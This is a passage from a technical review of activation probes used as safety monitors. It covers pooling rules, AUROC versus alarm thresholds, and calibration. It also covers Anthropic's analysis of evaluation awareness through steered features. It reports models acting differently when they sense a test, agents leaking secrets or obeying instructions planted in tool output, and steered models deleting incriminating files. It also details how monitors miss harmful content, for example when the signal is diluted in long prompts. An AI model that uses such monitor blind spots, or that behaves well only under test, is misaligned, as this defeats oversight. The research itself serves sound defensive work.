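Probing the last token worked best for detecting sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. In these texts, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, for example that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant answers in one short sentence. Sycophantic and candid answers begin with the same words and usually differ only in the last one, "Germany" or "Kyrgyzstan". The best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.879 on a test set about arithmetic, and the two mean-pooled probes scored lowest. Attention pooling stayed competitive because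 it can learn which tokens to weight. In one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer, whereas a mean over a 12-token reply gives each token about 8%.

Bajwa and Poesio's results for deception are harder to attribute to pooling. Over both test sets that differed from the training data, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722 with the mean and 0.571 with the last token. But a last-token probe built from the difference between the class averages reached 0.696, so changing how the direction was computed closed most of the gap. They also chose the layer by testing mean-pooled probes, which could favour the mean, although the last token still did better on sycophancy.

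In one of the best-known studies of deception probes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research also average the probe's scores over all tokens of a response. Bajwa and Poesio report that this logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has an AUROC of 0.964 on scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. The mean-pooled probe on the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 0.706 on the same scenarios. Both probes average token scores, so the pooling rule cannot explain the gap, which Bajwa and Poesio suspect is due to model size. The 0.964 also does not show that averaging is better than other pooling rules for detecting deception.

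Sadeghi and Becker compared the probe score at the last token with the maximum and the mean over tokens, for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. The truthfulness probe had to separate true from false answers to questions, and the sentiment probe had to separate positive from negative reviews. They pooled scores only over the tokens of the answer or the review. The table gives the AUROC for the last token and the change in AUROC under the other rules.

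| Concept and model | Last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The maximum was worse in all six cases. In the worst case, the chance that a false answer outscored a true one rose from about 3% to 13%. For the mean, only the losses on truthfulness in Llama and Gemma remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaging may not hurt results for sentiment because a review expresses sentiment throughout.

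Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. For the maximum, they computed the direction from the states at the last token and then applied it to every token. States at earlier tokens can have a different average and spread, so a direction that works at the end of a text may give meaningless high scores in the middle. For the mean, they recomputed the direction from averaged states. They also tried the maximum with those directions, and it never beat the last token, but they did not fit a direction to the individual tokens at all positions. The maximum's poor results therefore show that a last-token direction transfers badly to other positions, but not how well the maximum would do with a direction made for it.

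In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) ran a broader comparison of 19 pooling rules across 17 concepts and three models, training a new linear probe for each rule. The benchmark pools the internal states before scoring them. With a linear probe, the score of the average state equals the average of the scores, so the order doesn't matter when pooling by the mean. It does matter when pooling by the maximum, because the largest value in each dimension can come from a different token, and the resulting vector may not resemble the state at any position.

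The best rule, which combines averages over windows of the text, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Switching between two methods of computing the direction changed the AUROC far more, by about 0.15. Pooling mattered most on six concepts of intermediate difficulty, where the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The average gain is smaller because it includes six concepts so easy that every rule scored above 0.90, and several others that were close to chance under every rule. Nearly all the passages had 300 to 500 tokens, so the benchmark doesn't test how well the rules work on shorter or longer texts.

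### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts and chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts. To test the probes on long prompts, they added the contents of code repositories before a request, after it, or both. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

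Several of the probes in Kramár and colleagues' experiments have more than one head. Each head has its own set of learned directions, and the probe adds up the heads' results. For example, the 20-head maximum probe finds the highest token score for each of 20 directions and adds these 20 scores. The probe they selected for further work slides a 10-token window along the text, computes an attention-weighted average in each window and takes the highest of these averages.

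| Probe | Short harmful prompts missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.01% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 0.6% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
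| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 1.12% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

On short prompts, the six probes performed similarly. On long ones, the mean-pooled probe missed almost every harmful prompt, while the 20-head maximum probe caught all of them but also flagged most of the harmless ones. The selected probe had low rates of both errors, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

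The results are consistent with averaging diluting the scores of harmful tokens. A harmful request that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt accounts for 0.011% of the tokens being averaged. If its tokens score 10 points above the surrounding code, they raise the mean by only 0.0011.

### Ranking, thresholds and training

A high error rate on long prompts can have at least three causes, each with its own remedy. The pooled scores may rank harmful prompts no higher than harmless ones, in which case no threshold helps. The ranking may be good but the scores may have shifted, so that a threshold chosen on short prompts is too high or too low. Or the probe may have learned its directions under different conditions from those it is used in.

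An AUROC computed only on long prompts would measure the ranking. The error rates at one threshold say less about it, but they do set limits. If a probe flags a share $t$ of harmful prompts and a share $f$ of harmless ones, every flagged harmful prompt outranks every harmless prompt that it did not flag, and every missed harmful prompt ranks below every flagged harmless one. Therefore

$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t).$$

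For the selected probe on long prompts, this puts the AUROC between 0.958 and 0.9996, so its ranking must be good. The AUROC could be between 0.18 and 1 for the 20-head maximum probe, and between 0.01 and 0.995 for the mean-pooled probe. We therefore cannot determine from the published error rates alone whether a new threshold would have made either of these two probes work well.

For the mean, there is good reason to expect that it would not, because some code looks more suspicious than other code. If the average score varied between prompts with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the 0.0011 added by a harmful request would be about 1% of a standard deviation. The AUROC would then be about 0.503, and the probe would in effect be ranking prompts by their repositories. Dilution alone would not cause this. If all code had exactly the same average score, an increase of 0.0011 would still put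 every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Consistent with this explanation, the probe flagged few long prompts of either kind, 0.87% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

A misplaced threshold is more likely to explain errors with the maximum. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 2 would flag about 0.3% of harmless texts with 100 tokens and practically all of those with a million. At either length, a threshold of 5 would separate harmless texts from those with a harmful token scoring 8. The 20-head probe had no misses and many false alarms. A threshold set too low for long texts would produce these errors, although a poor ranking could too. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by setting the threshold on harmless prompts of the same length and counting how many harmful prompts score above it.

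The number of heads may also matter, because each head adds another maximum that rises with prompt length. A maximum probe with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts and missed 0.4% of the harmful ones. However, the results of maximum-pooled probes varied widely between training runs, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

Even a threshold that transfers well depends on the relative weight given to missed attacks and false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues counted a missed attack one fifth as heavily in choosing the threshold, the selected design missed 9.96% of long harmful prompts instead of 3.03% and flagged 0.37% of harmless ones instead of 1.23%.

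The attention probe gives the clearest evidence that training matters. With the same formula, it missed 87.88% of long harmful prompts when trained without long prompts and 1.34% when trained with them. Suppose again that a request has 100 tokens. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request's tokens receive half the attention weight if $q \cdot h_t$ is 2.2 higher for them than for the rest, since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9 and the other tokens outnumber them nine to one. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the gap has to be 9.1. Training on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap. Including long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues looked for rules that work at lengths absent from the training data.

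Changing the pooling rule after training can also cause errors. A probe that Kramár and colleagues trained with attention pooling, then scored by the maximum, flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts and 70.49% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. A probe trained with the maximum from the start flagged only 3.28% of those conversations. They are much shorter than the long prompts, so length alone cannot explain the errors. The errors probably arise because attention training hardly penalises a high score on a token that receives almost no weight, whereas the maximum picks out such tokens. Sadeghi and Becker's last-token directions may have failed under the maximum for a similar reason, since nothing constrained their scores at earlier positions.

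Such a switch does not always do harm. The selected design, trained with rolling means, had similar error rates on long prompts when scored by the plain maximum for each head: it missed 1.73% of the harmful ones and flagged 1.85% of the harmless ones. The moving-average probe in the table is another example. It is trained in the same way as the mean-pooled probe, but it scores a prompt by the highest value of a running average that gives the current token half the weight. This cut the misses on long prompts from 99.13% to 1.73%, so the token scores contained evidence that was lost in the mean. False alarms rose to 13.55% on long prompts and 75.41% on the harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

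### Matching the rule to the target

Rescaling the token scores doesn't affect comparisons between maxima, but text length does, because the maximum tends to rise as a text gains tokens, whatever the scale. A monitor that uses the maximum therefore needs a threshold set for the text lengths it will encounter, or a window that reduces the influence of isolated high scores.

The choice of rule depends first on what the text score should represent. A harmful request can occupy a tiny part of a prompt, so the score should respond to a single passage however much text surrounds it. The stakes of a conversation may depend on all of it, which is a reason to use the mean or attention. When the last word decides whether a reply is sycophantic, the last token is enough. The best rule can differ even between closely related tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes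 probes for whether a sentence concerns environmental, social or governance issues. The last token worked best for environmental issues. A maximum over the internal states worked best for the other two, possibly because only a few tokens in those sentences carry a strong signal.

The choice of pooling method also depends on the expected text lengths. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source. The ordinary attention probe had the highest median AUROC there, 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the maximum-pooled versions. Those results alone would give a developer no reason to avoid attention, but the same design, trained on short prompts, missed seven out of eight harmful requests in the long ones.

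## Tests of probe scores as alarms

Whether a monitor makes a model safer depends on how much harmful activity scores above its threshold and how much harmless work does. AUROC measures neither, because it averages over all pairs of a harmful and a harmless example, including pairs that matter only if an operator can tolerate false alarms on half of all traffic.

### High AUROC without detection

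The upper limit on AUROC used above for the Gemini probes, $1 - f(1-t)$, shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect no harmful examples. For a monitor that flags 5% of harmless examples ($f = 0.05$) and no harmful ones ($t = 0$), the limit is 0.95. A monitor comes close to this limit when every harmful example scores just below the top 5% of harmless ones. Each harmful example outranks 95% of the harmless ones, but no harmful example sets off the alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 can miss every harmful example.

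*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases close to this limit. It tests four detectors that read a model's internals to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass safety training. One family of jailbreaks adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 against this family. It caught 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts, and all of them at a slightly lower threshold that flagged 7.6%. On Llama-3, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.918 and caught 0.2% of the attacks. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average over twelve families, although their average AUROC was as high as 0.962.

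AUROC also doesn't measure when an alarm occurs. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained probes to warn that a model was about to get stuck repeating itself. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses raised any alarm. In one model, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before the loop as the probe at the worst layer. A rule that fires only when a response reaches the length limit also had an almost perfect AUROC, even though it fires too late to give any warning.

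An agent may call a model dozens of times during one task, and each scored call is a row in the evaluation data. An AUROC computed over rows therefore gives a harmless task with 100 calls 20 times the weight of one with five. But if an operator halts a task at the first flag, a false alarm stops one task in either case. For that operator, the alarm unit (the unit for which one alarm is counted) is the task rather than the call.

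### From calls to tasks

Suppose a monitor flags each harmless call with probability $p$, and a task has $n$ calls. If the calls are independent, the whole task passes without a flag with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the false-alarm rate per task is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Calls per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a false alarm, at 5% per call | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

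Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per task with ten calls requires a rate of about 0.5% per call. Halting on any flag is the same as comparing the task's maximum score with the threshold, so false alarms increase with the number of calls for the same reason that a maximum rises with the length of a text.

Calls within a task are rarely independent, and without independence the rate per task can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger than 1). Consider 20 harmless tasks with ten calls each, and a monitor that flags 10 of the 200 calls. The monitor interrupts 5% of tasks if all ten flags fall in one task, and 50% if they fall in ten different tasks. Both cases could have the same 200 scores and the same AUROC over calls. More data on individual calls would therefore not determine the rate per task unless the data also recorded which task each call belongs to.

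*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a probe on episodes in which one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. The probe scored each of the second agent's calls before that agent wrote anything. For agents running on Qwen3-32B, it had an AUROC of 0.98 on new episodes. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret. At that threshold, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret (82%). But the episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of these episodes had at least one flag. If flags were independent, about 69% would have had one. Flags therefore clustered in certain episodes, but halting on any flag would still be impractical because it would stop most of the episodes in which the agent never gave in.

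The probe caught 10 of the 38 leaks (26%) when the threshold was strict enough to flag only about 5% of these refusing episodes. Raghav chose this threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off, so even 26% may be optimistic. A threshold set on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of the refusing test episodes instead of 5%. The 82% figure is the relevant one if each flag only sends one call to a reviewer, and the 26% figure is relevant if a flag halts the agent.

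### How many harmless tasks a threshold needs

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that any step of a safe sequence raises an alarm. To limit this risk, developers need a calibration set of harmless units that they did not use for training. The finite threshold they can take from $m$ such units that allows the fewest false alarms is the highest score in any of them.

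Let $c$ be the level that exactly 5% of harmless units exceed. The highest calibration score is too low a threshold only if it lies below $c$, which requires all $m$ units to score below $c$. For independent units, this has probability $0.95^m$. Keeping that probability to 5% or less requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4,$$

so at least 59 units. A limit of 10% false alarms requires 29 units, and a limit of 1% requires 299. Fifty-nine calls from the same task do not qualify, because they are not independent. Nor does reaching the minimum mean that the monitor will detect anything at the resulting threshold.

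With more harmless units, a lower-ranked score can serve as the threshold. With 100 units, still at 95% confidence, the threshold can be the second-highest score for a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, or the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

### An audit of four monitors

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied this procedure to probes in four settings. The first uses McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes benchmark.

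| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Negative units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | One security case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent's task will fail | One task template, with several runs | 23 |

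In each setting, Gao compared a probe on activations with a monitor that used only visible text, and with a combination of the two. The text monitors used word statistics and, in all settings but the first, forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. For each unit, Gao took the highest score among its negative attempts (those without the predicted event) and used these maxima to set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. The thresholds stayed fixed for the test.

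| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detected, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes, activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes, both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
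| LASR, activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| LASR, both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activations at last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, both | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, mean-pooled activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

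Activations helped in the first two settings. Adding them to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). For refusals, the probe alone caught more than the text monitor and raised fewer false alarms, so a difference in strictness cannot explain the gain. About a fifth of the LASR test requests appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor still gained 8 points on the rest. At the 10% setting the gains were smaller, and for high-stakes inputs the interval included zero. No monitor reached 80% detection, the minimum Gao had set in advance.

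On AgentDojo, the mean-pooled probe had the highest AUROC, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Its AUROC is not directly comparable with the other three, because it measures the ranking of single attempts and they measure the ranking of whole cases. The probe also raised no false alarms at either setting, so its thresholds may have been higher than the test cases required.

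The other three AgentDojo monitors raised too many false alarms, at rates between 18.7% and 20% with thresholds meant for 10%. The last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more would be only 0.17% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets covered different user tasks, so adding more cases from the calibration tasks would not have removed the difference.

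On ST-WebAgentBench, 23 negative units were too few for either setting. Even if the threshold were their highest score, there would be a 9% chance ($0.9^{23}$) that the true false-alarm rate was above 10%, and Gao allowed only a 5% chance. The procedure therefore set no threshold, so the monitor could never raise an alarm, and reporting zero false alarms would have been misleading.

Gao also retrained the refusal probe to rank well only at false-alarm rates from 0% to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. AUROC and detection can therefore move in opposite directions, and a developer who selected probes by AUROC would have discarded the better alarm. The test does not show that this way of training is reliably better, because it was exploratory and used data whose results Gao had already seen,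 and a similar attempt for the 5% setting cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### One attempt or ten

The AgentDojo test required 40 cases with an unsafe attempt but had only 38. The shortfall makes little difference to the main result. The mean-pooled probe detected none of the 38 at that threshold, and the 95% interval for its detection rate extends only to about 9%, so it would have been a poor alarm on cases like these.

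The choice of ten attempts per case matters more. It suits a system that retries a task, but many systems run a task once. When Gao kept only the first attempt at each case and set new thresholds, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% setting rose from 5.3% to 35.7%, and the combined monitor's rose from 2.6% to 14.3%. The threshold can be lower because a single attempt gives fewer chances for a false alarm. These figures are uncertain because only 14 first attempts were unsafe. Gao repeated this for each of the ten attempts. Only four had enough safe cases to set a 5% threshold, and the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 4.8% to 35.7% across those four.

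Counting all ten attempts also doesn't simulate a system that stops at its first alarm. The results are good evidence that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, but they come from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter agent and one type of attack, so they give little indication of how often probes fail in practice.

### Thresholds on other traffic

Other studies have found that false-alarm rates change with the harmless traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions. A linear probe then flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate down to about 5% or less, but lowered average detection from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna.

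Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared probes with the model's own refusals. On prompts like the training data, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. They then reworded harmful prompts to look harmless and harmless ones to look harmful, and set each probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. A linear probe applied at the end of the user's request caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts, and the models' refusals caught 32.1%. When they instead set the threshold using harmless requests with violent-sounding words, the same probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

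Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report much better results under a strict definition of a false alarm, which counts any harmless transcript that contains a flag. Their probe is a small recurrent network trained on the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam, using over a million labelled passages from agents' transcripts. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. On the test transcripts, which have a median length of about 19,000 tokens, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless transcripts. With the same thresholds, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens.

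A low false-alarm rate per unit is therefore achievable even when each unit has many chances to trigger a false alarm. Alfano and colleagues had far more training data than Gao, and their calibration and test transcripts came from the same mix of sources, which makes it easier for a threshold to carry over. Their comparison on single requests is still consistent with Gao's findings about AUROC. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but all three language models that read the text ranked requests better at false-alarm rates below 10%.

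### Alarms that start a second check

A false alarm does less harm if it only triggers another check. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes inputs at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text. They concluded that probes like theirs were unsuitable as the only monitor when false alarms directly affect users, but could work as a first filter.

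*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. A linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of all queries.

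Even at such a low rate, it matters whether false alarms are counted per query or per user. If flags were independent, a user who sent 1,000 harmless queries would have up to a 39% chance of at least one refusal. But flags probably cluster among users who ask about sensitive subjects such as chemistry, so most users would have a lower risk and a few would have a much higher one.

Adding a second monitor does not always improve detection. Raghav paired the probe with a monitor that read the same input as text, and halted an episode only if both flagged the same call. When at most one in twenty refusing episodes could be halted, the best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaks, one fewer than the probe alone. At such strict thresholds the text monitor missed most leaks, so requiring agreement discarded some that the probe had found. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a lenient threshold for the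 probe and average its score with a classifier's. They found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

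## Feature activations in published safety assessments

Alarms apply to one text at a time, but developers also use internal readings to support general statements about a model in its system card, the report on its tests that they publish at release. Several of Anthropic's cards use such readings to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When a model mentions that it is being tested, it rarely does anything harmful in that test, so good results may not carry over to real use. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, and then only its internal state would reveal this. Such analyses now appear regularly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on model internals.

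### One feature in two versions of a model

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about equally well on others. For each of several sets of text, Anthropic averaged every feature's activation over tokens and looked for the features whose averages changed most between the two versions. Four of the sets give the model a tempting chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence or blackmailing someone.

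Several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most on these four sets. Anthropic selected four features for further study. The table gives their ranks, with a dash where a feature was outside the top ten.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
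| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

Anthropic concludes that the model's internal representation of these scenarios as artificial grew stronger during training. It suspects that the model could recognise tests from the start and that this ability only became more salient, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was not unusually good at recognising tests when asked.

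The claim that "fake or suspicious content" increased concerns one feature in two versions of the model. Its arbitrary unit does not matter, because the same autoencoder read both versions. But the text has to stay the same too. If the finished model writes that a scenario looks like a test, the feature may become more active because of those words. On three of the four sets, Anthropic averaged over prompts and responses, and acknowledges that this could explain the increase there. On the synthetic honeypots it used only the prompts. If both versions read the same $n$ tokens, the change in the average is

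$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(z_t^{\text{final}} - z_t^{\text{early}}\right),$$

which is the mean change at each token and cannot come from a difference in wording. This is the cleanest comparison in the card, but only two of the four features are in its top ten.

A feature can also become more active because the internal states have grown longer, as Naihin and Stambler's work implies. In the card, feature activations barely changed on randomly chosen documents of the kind used in pretraining, so post-training did not lengthen states everywhere. It could still have lengthened them on text that resembles a chat or a task.

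An average also does not show where an increase occurs. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on 10 of 100 tokens and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.2. The average doubles if the feature also has an activation of 2 on 10 more tokens, if its activation doubles on the same 10 tokens, or if one more token has an activation of 20. Anthropic reports that the four features are strongly active on many tokens of the misalignment tests, which makes a single extreme token a less likely explanation. It does not specify whether it pooled the tokens of all prompts, which would give long prompts more weight, or averaged within each prompt first.

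### One feature against a million others

Calling a feature one of the ten most increased compares it with the rest of the dictionary. One of the four features is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably contains more than a million features. Since each feature has its own unit, the ranking may depend on how the autoencoder normalises its directions. The card does not describe this normalisation or specify whether Anthropic ranked differences or ratios.

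Whether features are ranked by difference or by ratio can change which one comes first. Suppose the average for "fake content" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the average for a feature that marks colons rises from 5 to 6. The colon feature has the larger difference, 1 against 0.4, but "fake content" has the larger ratio, 3 against 1.2. If "fake content" alone were measured in a unit one tenth as large, its average would rise from 2 to 6, and it would have the larger difference as well. Ratios don't depend on the unit, but they can be enormous for a feature that was almost never active before.

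The published lists also contain many features with no obvious connection to tests. A feature for colons in structured data ranks sixth on the honeypots, and one for sexual roleplay ranks first on the financial crimes. A reader who expected signs of evaluation awareness could pick out the features that fit and ignore the others. The ranking would therefore be weak evidence that the model recognises tests.

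Anthropic used the ranking mainly to choose what to test next, and its dependence on units does much less harm there. Other units might have put different features on the list, but inhibiting "fake or suspicious content" would have the same effect on the model however researchers had found it. A poor ranking can make researchers miss an important feature, but it doesn't invalidate an experiment on the features they chose.

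### What happened when Anthropic inhibited them

Anthropic tested 14 directions in the model's internal state. They included the four features and six others, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. Each of the remaining four was the difference between the internal states at the last tokens of two prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. Anthropic steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token position, and counted misaligned actions.

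| Test | Responses that mention a test, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, one direction inhibited | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

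Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten randomly chosen features at the same strength and found no misaligned actions in about 1,000 trials. Each percentage point on the honeypots is a single prompt, so a rate of 1% or 2% for one of 14 directions means little by itself, but the control result makes a rate of 8% or 9% harder to dismiss.

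Using directions derived from pairs of prompts makes the result less dependent on the autoencoder. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files without mentioning a test. After Anthropic inhibited the direction that separates testing from ordinary conversation, the model deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. Anthropic also considers whether the steering impaired the model's reasoning.

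A successful intervention on a direction does not prove that the model normally uses that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and co-authors, in which a direction combines a part that tracks the concept without affecting the output and a normally dormant part that can affect it. Changing the activation along this direction alters the answer through a route that the model did not previously use. Anthropic raises a related concern that its directions might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but considers this unlikely because the paired prompts do not refer to good or bad conduct.

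Anthropic tuned the strength of the intervention to produce the largest visible effect without garbling the model's text, so the intervention may have changed the internal state far more than training did. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can affect behaviour, but not how much of the improvement during training is due to them.

To study the features without steering, Anthropic sampled the early snapshot ten times on each of the 100 honeypot prompts, because the finished model mentioned tests too often for a good comparison. Among responses that did not mention a test, the token averages of the four features were only slightly better than chance at predicting misalignment, and averages over only the prompts were worse predictors. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour.

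Even this result is less precise than one would expect from 1,000 responses, for two reasons. All ten responses to a prompt have the same prompt average, so the second comparison can distinguish only between the 100 prompts. Anthropic also used the sum of the four averages as a classifier, and each feature's weight in that sum depends on its unit. The results for individual features don't have this second problem.

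The experiments support Anthropic's conclusion that evaluation awareness accounts for some but not all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests. The averages alone could not have supported this conclusion. Later cards also show why causal tests are necessary. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour. An intervention can also have the opposite effect from what a label suggests. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview towards peaceful or relaxed emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions.

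### What the labels rest on

Describing an activation as a sign of "fake content" assumes the feature's label is right. Anthropic interpreted features by reading passages that activate them and checking which output tokens they promote. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people wrote the labels for selected features, including "fake or suspicious content".

The passages that activate a feature most strongly can make it look simpler than it is. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early Google language model. A neuron's top sentences could suggest one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, so its top sentences may have something in common that the neuron does not respond to elsewhere.

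Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how this happens in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. If every doctor in a collection is male and every man is a doctor, no passage can show whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men. Telling them apart requires other text, such as a sentence about a female doctor. They also cite a case in which a refusal feature found in chats failed to generalise to web text. The output tokens that Anthropic inspected provide separate evidence for a label, because they concern a feature's effect rather than the passages that activate it. For the label "fake or suspicious content", these tokens include "fake" and "fraud".

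Nobody can check the labels of a million features by hand, so researchers have one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which passages will activate it. The feature's interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions. In 2025, Heap and colleagues tested whether a high average score over features shows that an autoencoder has found concepts the model learned. They trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the average scores were similar for trained and random models in several of the settings tested.

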